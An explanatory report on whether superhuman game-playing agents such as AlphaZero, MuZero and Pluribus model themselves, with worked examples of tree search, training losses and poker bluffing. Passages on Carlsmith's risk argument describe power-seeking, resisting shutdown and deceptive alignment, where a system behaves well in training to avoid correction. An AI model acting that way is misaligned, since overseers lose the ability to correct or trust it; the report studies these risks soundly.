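# Superhuman game-playing and control agents that have no model of themselves

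## What the argument claims and what counts as a model of oneself

Several computer programs now play board games far better than any human. The best known come from Google DeepMind. Its Go program AlphaGo learned from millions of positions from tens of thousands of human games, and in 2016 it defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, made its first moves at random and improved by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee, as Quanta Magazine (2018) reported. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and a later program, MuZero, learns its own model of each game it plays. Engineers have also built robot controllers that outperform expert humans at a few physical skills.

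None of these systems represents the circumstances in which it operates. AlphaGo held information about the black and white stones on a grid and about which moves tend to win. When it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, in May 2017, nothing in the program represented Ke Jie, the room, or the company behind it. The version that beat Lee Sedol depended on 48 specialised chips, according to Scientific American, but held no information about them.

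People who write about the future of AI sometimes draw a general lesson from this. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. These systems outperform the best humans at what they do.
2. They have no model of themselves.
3. So very high competence does not require a model of oneself.
4. So an AI system able to do powerful work in the real world, such as scientific research or business strategy, may not need one either.

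Scott Alexander (2021) made the argument briefly in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, replying to a reader who said that narrow AI would never lead to superintelligence because nothing in the algorithms becomes self-aware. Alexander answered that computers without self-awareness already win at chess, Go and the strategy video game StarCraft, and he bet that they could also do whatever else people think requires self-awareness. He meant this as a reason to keep worrying about AI. Other people could use the same argument as a reason to relax, since a very capable system with no conception of itself sounds easier to live with than one with such a conception.

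Steps 1 to 3 can all be true and step 4 still false. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person without any information about other people, but nobody would conclude that a diplomat can do without such information. Go is much better evidence than multiplication, because it takes planning and judgement, but the argument still infers from one task to a different one. It therefore needs a reason to think that research or business strategy resembles Go in the respects that make a self-model unnecessary there. Those respects include fixed rules about what a player may do, a fully visible position, and a best move that doesn't depend on who built the player or what hardware it runs on. Alexander himself acknowledged a limit of this kind when he wrote that AlphaZero could not learn to invent rockets, because rocketry is not a board game that a program can play against itself while observing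 its mistakes.

The argument still has some force as a warning against assuming that a machine must have an ability because humans use it to do the same task. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work on AI risk comes up below, calls the track record of such claims "quite poor". Given the game programs, the fact that humans have self-models is no longer a reason to expect them in powerful AI, but the tasks that AI does may still be one.

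Step 2 is also open to question, because "model of oneself" can mean several things, and the game programs have a model of themselves in at least one of these senses. Seeing which senses apply requires a rough understanding of how the programs learn.

### How a program learns a board game

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to more reward more likely. In Go, the reward can be just a single number at the end of the game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

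Suppose that it is Black's turn and that a white stone has only one empty point left beside it. Under the rules, Black can capture the stone by playing on that point. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the program observes to its actions. Here it might give the capture a probability of 0.6, a move elsewhere on the board 0.25, and spread the rest over the other legal moves. A *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no draws, the value of a position *s* for Black is

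v(*s*) = P(Black wins from *s*) − P(Black loses from *s*),

so a position that Black wins seven times out of ten has a value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A *world model* is an internal predictor of how the environment responds to actions. In this case it predicts that if Black plays on the empty point, the white stone leaves the board and White moves next. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, which do this job perfectly; MuZero learns a predictor from experience. Given a world model and a value function, a program can look ahead: it tries the capture inside the model, adds White's likely replies, and compares the values of the positions that result.

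In *self-play*, copies of the same program play against each other. In the simplest version, after each game the training procedure makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, and shifts the value estimates towards the actual result. Over many games, a program that starts out playing randomly becomes a strong player.

The training procedure acts on the network from outside. It changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, without giving the network any description of the procedure. A network can therefore carry the effects of millions of training games and contain no information that training took place. The word "self" in "self-play" is a little misleading here, because a system can learn by itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, without learning about itself. Self-learning is one of the properties that Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*,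 groups under "self-x-ness", one of three dimensions along which he places AI systems. The other two are generalisation and grounding (roughly, the connection between symbols and the things they stand for).

Self-play does give the program one kind of information about itself, though. The value it learns estimates who will win if both sides keep playing roughly as the program does, so the estimate depends on the program's own habits. According to Scientific American, AlphaGo Zero was soon able to anticipate its own moves and their effect on the result. If any information about oneself counts as a self-model, then AlphaGo Zero has one and step 2 is false.

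### Four kinds of self-model

In the broadest useful sense, a self-model is any information a system holds about itself and uses to choose actions. Like much recent research on "awareness" in AI, this definition makes no reference to consciousness. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines awareness as the ability to take in information, keep it and use it to pursue a goal. The paper recommends assessing awareness along separate dimensions, because a system may be sophisticated in one and have almost nothing in another. That advice suits game programs and robots well, and for them four kinds of self-model need to be distinguished.

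An agent's model of its body is information about its own limbs, motors, delays or damage. A walking robot has one if, after a motor in its left hind leg weakens, some internal signal registers the weakness and the robot shifts its weight in response. A Go program has no body in this sense because someone or something else places the stones.

An agent has a model of its own behaviour if it predicts what it will do next or would do in another situation. AlphaGo Zero is a narrow case because it anticipates its own moves only in Go positions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022, revised 2025) cites a broader case, in which experiments found that language models described habits they had picked up in training, although the training data did not describe those habits.

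A model of one's own reliability is an estimate of where the agent's judgements are likely to be wrong. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a question-answering system that benefits from "knowing what it knows", which means that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be right. The value function of a Go program is not a reliability estimate, although it can look like one. A value of 0.4 expresses uncertainty about who will win, but it doesn't indicate whether the position belongs to a type that the program regularly misjudges.

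Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is a trained system, how it is trained and deployed, and who oversees it. Ngo and colleagues list examples of knowledge that a system with a high degree of situational awareness could use: that it is a machine-learning system running on physical hardware, which algorithms and data its makers probably used, which behaviour its supervisors are looking for, and how people might deploy other copies of it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) sets a demanding standard with three conditions. The model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, be able to recognise which of these stages it is in, and have self-locating knowledge, meaning that it applies what it knows to itself. The third condition is separate because a man might know many facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he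 is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might know how systems of its type could score well on a safety test but not use those facts because it doesn't connect them to its own case.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple test for self-location that instructs the reader to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model passes by answering in German. No comparable test exists for AlphaGo, because its inputs and outputs cannot express such a question or its answer.

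The argument from game programs concerns situational awareness. Step 2 is very plausible for AlphaGo and its successors on that reading, but doubtful on the broad one. Writers who don't distinguish the two readings reach opposite conclusions about the same machine. Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, counts an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent as self-aware because its models contain a special concept of "its own actions". AlphaZero meets this standard, since it treats its own moves differently from its opponent's, but that is far from situational awareness, such as knowing about DeepMind.

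The field uses "situational awareness" in two senses. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides awareness into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness, and *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test suite for language models, adopts the same division. Both use situational awareness to mean keeping an accurate picture of the external environment and anticipating how it will change, an older sense from the study of human performance. A Go program has superb situational awareness within Go by that definition, but none by the definition of Berglund and colleagues. The AI safety literature mostly uses the latter definition, as does this report.

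The kinds also need not arrive in a fixed order. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) arranges situational awareness in five levels, from lowest to highest: recognising oneself as an AI, telling testing from real use, understanding one's training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's own future, and predicting one's own behaviour and the limits of one's reasoning. It rates leading language models as robust on the first level and emerging on the second. AlphaGo Zero fits this order badly, because it predicts its own moves, which is a small part of the highest level, but cannot recognise itself as an AI. The levels may describe how these abilities develop in language models, which read about AI systems in their training text, but they are a poor guide to systems that learn by playing a board game.

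### Carlsmith's three properties

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the most careful account of where game programs fit in an argument about AI risk. Carlsmith worries that AI systems with faulty objectives might gain and keep power over people, and he holds that this requires a system with three properties.

*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans on tasks that, when done at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Superhuman Go play does not meet the definition because winning at Go brings little power. *Agentic planning* means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. He does not require any particular algorithm, only that the system does something close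 enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. *Strategic awareness* means that the models used in planning are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over humans and the real-world environment. As a rough test, the system's models should allow it to answer, about as well as a person could, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The system should also use those same models to make its plans.

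Applied to systems that existed when he wrote, the definitions gave this result:

| System | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | No; its models stop at the Go board |
| AlphaZero and MuZero | Yes | No separate verdict, though the same reason applies |
| AlphaStar (plays StarCraft) | Open question | No verdict |
| Self-driving cars | Yes for various cars, as far as he understood them | Probably not |
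| Language models like GPT-3 | Unclear from their outputs | Only if they plan, and use broad world models to do it |
| Thermostats | No | No, since it presupposes planning |

AlphaStar carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, which looks like planning from the outside. Carlsmith was unsure whether anything inside it comes close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting in light of them. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, leaned towards thinking that nothing does. He judged that the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" probably fits AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2. On this view, neither program needs to understand what its objective is in order to achieve it. So even the claim that game programs plan is well supported only for those whose designers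 built the planning in.

Carlsmith separates planning from strategic awareness, and his argument needs both. A planner has a reason to seek power when its model predicts that power would help it reach its objective. Being switched off in the middle of a game would prevent AlphaGo from winning, but its model contains no switch and no person who might press it, so no amount of search would lead it to plan to stay on. Any harm such a system causes is limited by the power it already has, and the system does not resist when people step in. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) calls situational awareness a plausible precondition for successful power-seeking, since a system may need a sophisticated understanding of its own position to plan how to disempower humans. Situational awareness seems to be a precondition above all for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves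 well during training to avoid correction.

This is why step 4 matters. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he put it at more than 10 per cent. The estimate rests partly on his expectation that people will have strong incentives to build planners with strategic awareness, mainly because such systems would be so useful. He writes that he would take substantial comfort if they turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people care about. That comfort would be justified if something built like AlphaGo could run a research programme or a company.

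AlphaGo is imperfect evidence for that conclusion because its model leaves out not only AlphaGo but also people, money, computers and everything else that is not on the board. A system that planned for a company would need to model most of those other things. Strong support for step 4 would require a system that has a rich model of the world but is missing from it, and no game program is an example. Ngo thought such a system was possible, suggesting that a very advanced language or physics model trained on abstract third-person data might include neither itself nor its outputs in its picture of the world. Byrnes proposed building one on purpose. His oracle would learn to predict the contents of the internet, and its users would ask it for the least improbable scenario in which somebody cures cancer within ten years, then carry out the treatment themselves. One reader replied that a system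 trying to predict the world often does better if it represents itself as something that affects the world, and that nobody could tell in advance whether training would produce a system without a self-model. Byrnes accepted that his arguments were not airtight. He had also restricted the proposal to a system that answers questions and leaves the acting to humans. He wrote in a footnote that an agent built the same way would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model, unless there was some trick he had not thought of.

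## How AlphaZero and MuZero choose moves

Byrnes expected that an agent built like his oracle would soon start modelling itself. AlphaZero and MuZero are agents, and DeepMind published their designs in enough detail to check his expectation against them. The papers list all the networks' inputs and everything that training compares their outputs with, so a reader can see which facts about the program could reach the networks and whether learning those facts would help.

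### From a position to a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program that uses it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network's input as a stack of grids, each the size of the board. In chess, 12 grids mark where the pieces are, one for each of the six types of piece belonging to the player to move and one for each of the opponent's. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The stack includes these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it. Seven further grids give the colour of the player to move, the number of moves so far, each side's castling rights and the number of moves without progress, which can end a game in a draw. This makes 8 × 14 + 7 = 119 grids. Go uses 17 and shogi uses 362.

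The program always turns the board to face the player whose turn it is, so the grids distinguish the player to move from the opponent but don't indicate which one is AlphaZero.

The network produces two outputs from this input. The first is a probability for every move. In chess the network covers 4,672 conceivable moves, each defined by a starting square and one of 73 ways to move the piece there. The program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. These probabilities are called the *prior* because the network supplies them before any search. The second output is the value of the position, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. A draw counts as 0, so the value equals the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

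AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest prior. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores likely continuations many times and prefers the moves that turn out best. The search builds a tree of positions, and each simulation adds to it in three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each point until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
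2. It runs the network on that new position and stores the resulting prior and value.
3. It goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and updates each move's average value with the new estimate, seen from the side that made the move.

What counts as "most promising" depends on a formula. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, print it with the constants they used for both programs. At each position the search picks the move with the highest score, where

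score = *Q* + *c* · *P* · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move).

*Q* is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move, and *P* is the move's prior. The factor *c* is 1.25 + log((total visits + 19,653) / 19,652), which grows very slowly. Values in this formula run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, so 0.5 means an even game. The second term favors moves that have a high prior but few visits so far.

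Suppose that a position has three legal moves and that the search has made 100 visits. Then √100 = 10 and *c* is about 1.255:

| Move | *Q* | *P* | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 80 | 1.255 × 0.6 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.09 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.255 × 0.1 × 10 / 5 ≈ 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.3 | 16 | 1.255 × 0.3 × 10 / 17 ≈ 0.22 | 0.67 |

The next simulation explores B, although A has the best average and the highest prior, because B has had few visits. If that simulation returns 0.40, B's average drops to 0.48 and its score to 0.69, which is still the highest. A second 0.40 lowers B's score to 0.65, and the search moves to C. The three scores now lie between 0.64 and 0.67. This trade-off between *Q* and the bonus continues throughout a search, and *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) shows that the moves'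 scores get closer together as the search continues.

When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, here A. The result can change a lot during the search. On move 30 of one game against the chess engine Stockfish, AlphaZero examined pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually pushed another to d5.

The visit counts are information about the program's own calculations, and the program uses them to choose moves, so they are a self-model in the broadest sense. However, they do not model the program's reliability. A move can have a count of 80 even if the network has misjudged most of the positions that follow it. Chess engines of the time valued a move by the best line of play against the best replies, which passes the largest evaluation errors up to the final decision. AlphaZero instead averages over many positions, which requires no estimate of where the errors are, and Silver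 and colleagues argue that the errors then tend to cancel.

### Learning from its own games

In training, AlphaZero plays both sides of every game. It runs 800 simulations before each move and adds random noise to the prior at the current position, so that it sometimes explores moves it would otherwise ignore. It then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the number of visits each move received. If the search in the example had stopped after 100 visits, AlphaZero would have played A with probability 0.80, B with 0.04 and C with 0.16.

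These visit shares, written π, are the first training target. The second is the result of the game, *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out, the visit shares are available as soon as a search ends, but the program has to wait until the end of the game before it can attach a result to each position. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

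*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²,

where *v* is the network's value, *p*(*a*) is its prior for move *a*, and *c* is now a small constant unrelated to the one in the search formula.

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.1 and the player to move went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term penalises a prior that differs from the visit shares. In the example, the prior was 0.6 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C, and the penalty is 0.69. It would be lowest, at 0.60, if the prior had matched the visit shares of 0.80, 0.04 and 0.16. Training therefore raises the prior for A in similar positions and lowers it for B and C. The third term penalises large weights.

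The improved network then guides better searches, which supply better training targets. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best player so far and replaced that player only when a new one won 55 per cent of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generates games by playing the latest network against itself.

### Scale and match results

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions. It used 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised chips, to generate the training games. The chess network trained on 44 million games in nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four hours.

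AlphaZero played its first chess match against Stockfish in 2017 and lost none of the 100 games. Each side had one minute per move, and Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a longer match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. Stockfish now had 32 gigabytes of memory and a database of solved endgames. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* treated this match as an answer to complaints that the first had handicapped Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. DeepMind published only 210 of the games. AlphaZero also won 91.2 per cent of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo and 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

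AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, that AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of moves per decision, while a human grandmaster considers hundreds.

Stockfish has since retaken the lead in computer chess. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, it won the Top Chess Engine Championship that ended in April 2026 by 59 points to 41, its twelfth season title in a row. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, lost the previous six finals. Stockfish's lead doesn't affect the argument about self-models, which requires only that the programs be far better than people.

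*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. Its learning method is general, but each trained network plays only one game. The chess network has therefore never received a Go position and does not need to represent which game it is playing.

### MuZero plans without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, to list the legal replies and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero replaces them inside the search with a world model that it learns. Schrittwieser and colleagues build this from three functions, which they train together:

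- The *representation function* turns recent observations into an array of numbers called the hidden state: *s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ).
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ).
- The *prediction function* reads a prior and a value off a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board: (*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*s*ᵏ).

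In the Go position where Black can capture a white stone, the representation function encodes the last eight board positions as a hidden state. To look ahead, MuZero passes this hidden state and the capturing move to the dynamics function, which returns a new hidden state. From that, the prediction function estimates White's likely replies and who will win. MuZero uses the real rules only to exclude illegal moves in the actual position. Its search may include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

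To train the model, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game, feeds the moves actually played into the dynamics function, and compares its predictions with what happened. It does this for the starting position and for each of the next five steps. The loss is

*l* = Σₖ [ *l*ʳ(*u*ₖ, *r*ᵏ) + *l*ᵛ(*z*ₖ, *v*ᵏ) + *l*ᵖ(πₖ, *p*ᵏ) ] + *c*‖θ‖²,

with *k* running from 0 to 5. The three parts compare the predicted reward *r* with the observed reward *u*, the predicted value *v* with the later result *z*, and the prior *p* with the visit shares π from the search at that step. In board games the designers leave out the reward part, because nothing happens before the final result that could count as a reward.

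The loss does not compare the hidden state with the board. After the capture, the new hidden state does not have to show that the white stone is gone, or show stones at all, as long as it yields the right prior and value. Two positions that differ only in a detail that doesn't affect later play could share one hidden state. Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if planning in it gives the same rewards as planning in the real environment. Training is meant to produce value equivalence, but *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's models only partly achieve it.

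MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a smaller network. It also played 57 Atari video games from the screen image, and in 42 of them it beat the best earlier program that learned without planning. Its median score across these games was about 20 times that of human testers, counting random play as zero. But in *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored zero, while human testers averaged 4,753 points.

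MuZero learns its own representation, so the numbers in its hidden state have no labels, unlike AlphaZero's input grids, which have labels such as "opponent's knights". Nobody can therefore rule out a self-model in MuZero by checking a list of what the numbers stand for. The argument that it has none must rest on what information reaches the network and what the loss rewards.

### What goes in and what training rewards

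The table lists all the inputs to the networks and all the targets that training compares their outputs with.

| System | Inputs | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go | Both players' stones in the last 8 positions; colour to move | Visit shares; final result |
| AlphaZero, chess | Both players' pieces and repetitions in the last 8 positions; colour to move; move count; castling rights; moves without progress | Visit shares; final result |
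| AlphaZero, shogi | Both players' pieces, captured pieces and repetitions in the last 8 positions; colour to move; move count | Visit shares; final result |
| MuZero, board games | Much the same, but with the last 100 positions in chess; the move under consideration | Visit shares and final result, at the start and at each of 5 further steps |
| MuZero, Atari | The last 32 screen images; the last 32 actions; the action under consideration | Visit shares, later score and immediate reward, at the start and at each of 5 further steps |

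The middle column includes nothing about the chips, the company, the people who supervise the program, the training procedure, the opponent's identity or the clock. The software around the network contains a few settings that describe the program, such as the number of simulations and the estimated chance of winning at which it resigns (5 per cent in the 2017 matches). The network does not receive these settings, and the search cannot plan to change them.

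The training conditions still leave traces in the network. The visit shares come from searches of 800 simulations, so the prior reflects what a search of that size prefers. The results come from games with random exploration, so the values reflect slightly erratic play. Silver and colleagues also stopped chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length and scored them as draws, which is not a rule of either game. Since the network receives the move count, it could learn that positions close to the limit usually end in a draw. It would learn this the same way it learns the real rules about draws, so although this could look like knowledge about training, nothing would mark the limit as a decision by the people who trained it.

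Even if a fact about DeepMind did somehow reach the network, training would not reward the network for representing it. A piece of information lowers the loss only if it improves the forecast of the result, the visit shares or the reward. Let *x* be the fact that DeepMind runs the training. It is true in every training game, so for any position *s*

P(*z* | *s*, *x*) = P(*z* | *s*),

and the same holds for the visit shares and the rewards. The best forecast that uses *x* is no better than the best forecast without it, and the penalty on large weights makes it slightly costly to encode anything useless. A fact that varies between games fails in the same way unless it affects play. The number of the machine that generated a game, for instance, has no bearing on who wins.

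The search budget does affect play when it varies, as in KataGo, a later Go program. In *KataGo new run*, its developer, writing as lightvector, described training games in which a side with a large search budget gives a handicap to a side with a small one. The network receives a label for the budget of the side it is playing, and it learned to play aggressively with the large budget and solidly with the small one. It therefore uses a fact about the program's own computation to choose moves, but it cannot check whether the label is correct. A later post in *KataGo new run* (2020) explains that outside training the program searches just as much under either label, so a user who sets the label to "small budget" gets cautious moves from a program searching at full strength. The label only determines which of the two learned styles the network uses.

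KataGo also shows that leaving facts about the system out of the network's input was a choice. AlphaZero's designers kept the search budget fixed during training, so it would have been useless as an input. When such a fact varies and affects results, training can reward the network for using it, provided the network receives it as an input.

### A limited model of its own behaviour

The programs may still have a limited model of themselves. The first training target is the share of visits that the program's own search gave each move, so training the prior to match it amounts to training the network to predict the program's choices before the search has run. In the example, the network learned to predict that a search of the position would give 80% of its visits to move A and 20% to the other two moves combined.

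A variant called MuZero Reanalyze is an even clearer example. It searches positions from old games again with the latest network, and most of its training uses the new visit shares. Its prior is therefore trained mostly to predict what the program would do in those positions now, even if it played differently at the time. By the definition used here, an agent's prediction of what it would do in another situation is a model of its own behaviour.

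The prior predicts better in some games than in others. On Atari, MuZero still did well when Schrittwieser and colleagues limited it to one simulation per move, which means playing straight from the prior. They took this as a sign that the network had learned most of the benefit of searching. In Go, MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, and its play kept improving with longer searches, even at 10 seconds. The prior in Go is a useful first guess that the search often changes.

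The prior also helps to bring about the choice it predicts, since the search formula gives a larger bonus to moves with a high prior. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the mix of moves that maximises expected value minus a penalty for straying from the prior. AlphaZero therefore tends to depart from its predicted choice only when the gain in expected value outweighs the penalty. The prior appears to matter for its strength. In two of three simple tasks, He and colleagues found that planning with MuZero's learned model failed completely when they gave every action the same prior. The game programs are therefore poor evidence that a system can do without a model of its own behaviour, because they have one and rely heavily on it.

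The value function also depends on how the program plays, so a position that is theoretically won but too difficult for AlphaZero to win should get a low value. The link is even closer on Atari, where MuZero's network is trained to predict the score over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what will follow. The network therefore partly learns to predict a later estimate by the same program.

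The program trains against a copy of itself, and its search treats every opponent as a copy too. When a simulation reaches the other side's turn, the program flips the board to that side's perspective and runs the same network. When AlphaZero played Stockfish, it planned as if it were playing another AlphaZero. This assumption is sensible for a strong opponent, but specially trained opponents have since beaten superhuman Go programs by playing in ways that those programs handle badly.

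AlphaZero's policy network models the program's behaviour, but this does not amount to situational awareness. A system with situational awareness would have to apply the prediction to itself, and nothing in the network connects the predicted player with the system making the prediction. The original AlphaGo learned from human games, and a network trained on those moves with the same kind of loss would model human players. In both cases the network maps positions to probable moves, and it has no information about whether its training targets came from people or from the program. It also applies the same mapping to both sides of the board, so it does not distinguish what AlphaZero will do from what its opponent will do.

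The network cannot tell training from real use either, an ability that Berglund and colleagues also require. The program behaves differently in the two. In training it runs 800 simulations per move, adds noise and sometimes plays a move that it rates as second best. In the 2017 chess match it examined about 80,000 positions per second for a minute, or nearly five million per move, and always played the move with the most visits. But if the same position came up in both settings after the same moves, the network would receive the same 119 grids and return the same prior and value.

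## How programs for poker, Stratego and Diplomacy account for what others know about them

AlphaZero returns the same prior and value for a position no matter who the opponent is or what the opponent knows about AlphaZero. This costs it very little in chess and Go. Both players see the whole position, and whatever one of them gains the other loses, which makes the games *zero-sum*. Let *u*(π, σ) be a player's average result when she follows strategy π and her opponent follows σ. The best result she can guarantee is

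*v* = max over π of [ min over σ of *u*(π, σ) ].

A player whose strategy achieves this maximum gets at least *v* against any opponent. Her opponent's beliefs about her can affect the result only by changing σ, and the formula already assumes the worst σ. A perfect chess player could therefore publish her strategy and still be sure of getting at least *v*. Nobody knows a perfect strategy for chess or Go, so real programs have weaknesses that an opponent can learn. But AlphaZero became superhuman without any information about what its opponents expected it to do.

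Two-player poker is also zero-sum, so the same guarantee holds. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain it using the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time, and no opponent can beat that on average. In chess a player can simply always play the move with the highest value, but Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this approach is unsound when information is hidden. For example, a poker player whose bets follow predictably from her cards reveals those cards to her opponent.

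### A bluff in numbers

Suppose Ann and Bob are playing for a pot of $100. Bob holds a king. Ann holds an ace or a two with equal probability, and Bob doesn't know which. Ann can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or she can bet another $100. If she bets, Bob can fold and give her the pot, or call by adding $100, and then the higher card wins the whole pot.

| When Ann bets | Her average if Bob folds | Her average if Bob calls | Guaranteed |
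|---|---|---|---|
| Only with the ace | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| Always with the ace, half the time with the two | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| With either card | $100 | $50 | $50 |

If Ann bets only with the ace, Bob can fold whenever she bets, and she never earns more than the pot. If she always bets, he can call every time. If she always bets the ace and bets the two with probability *b*, she averages 50 + 50*b* dollars when Bob folds and 100 − 50*b* when he calls. These averages are equal at *b* = ½. She then holds the ace in two out of three bets, so when Bob calls, he loses $100 twice for every time he wins $200. He therefore breaks even on average whether he calls or folds.

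In equilibrium, Bob calls half the time, and an ace earns Ann $150 on average. If she never bluffed, he would always fold, and the ace would earn her $100. The ace and the bet are the same in both cases, so the extra $50 comes from what she would have done with a card she does not hold. To find a good strategy for the ace, Ann therefore has to decide what she would do with the two and consider how her bet looks to somebody who cannot see her card.

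### Pluribus works out every hand it could hold

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, which beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It first learns a rough strategy for the whole game by self-play, using a method called *counterfactual regret minimisation*. After each practice hand, the program goes back over one player's decisions and calculates how much more or less each alternative would have earned. The running total for an action *a* after *T* hands is its regret,

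*R*(*a*) = Σₜ [ value of *a* in hand *t* − value actually obtained in hand *t* ],

and actions with higher regret become more likely. In the example, while Bob folds to every bet, checking with the two builds up regret for not betting, so Ann begins to bluff. Once she bluffs too often, Bob builds up regret for folding and calls more. In two-player zero-sum games the average of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium. The calculation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing time.

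During play, Pluribus improves on the rough strategy by searching, but it cannot search the way a chess program does. Brown and Sandholm show why with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which one player chooses first and keeps the choice secret. If the second player picks each option a third of the time, a one-move search by the first player values Rock, Paper and Scissors equally, at zero, so she could choose Rock every time. The second player could then switch to Paper and always win. The value of a position at the end of the search depends on the searcher's own strategy, which an AlphaZero-style value function does not take into account.

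Pluribus accounts for what its opponents know about it in two ways. Its search lets every player choose among four ways of continuing, including ones biased towards folding, calling or raising, so that an unbalanced strategy does badly inside the search. It also tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand. It then calculates how it would play all of those hands, balancing its bets across them, before it selects the action for its actual hand.

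This calculation is a richer model of the program's own behaviour than AlphaZero's prior. AlphaZero predicts its moves in positions that might come up later in the game. Pluribus also calculates what it would do now with hands it does not hold, because its opponents cannot rule them out. The probabilities it assigns to its own possible hands are those that an observer who knew its strategy would infer from its bets. They do not describe what the people at the table actually believe, and Pluribus has no information about whether those players think it is a person or a program.

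In the main experiment, five professionals at a time played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus over 12 days. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening stake) per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Brown and Sandholm consider 48 a very high rate against such opponents, though the standard error leaves the exact rate uncertain. No theorem guarantees this success, because equilibrium strategies do not ensure that a player avoids losing on average when more than two people play.

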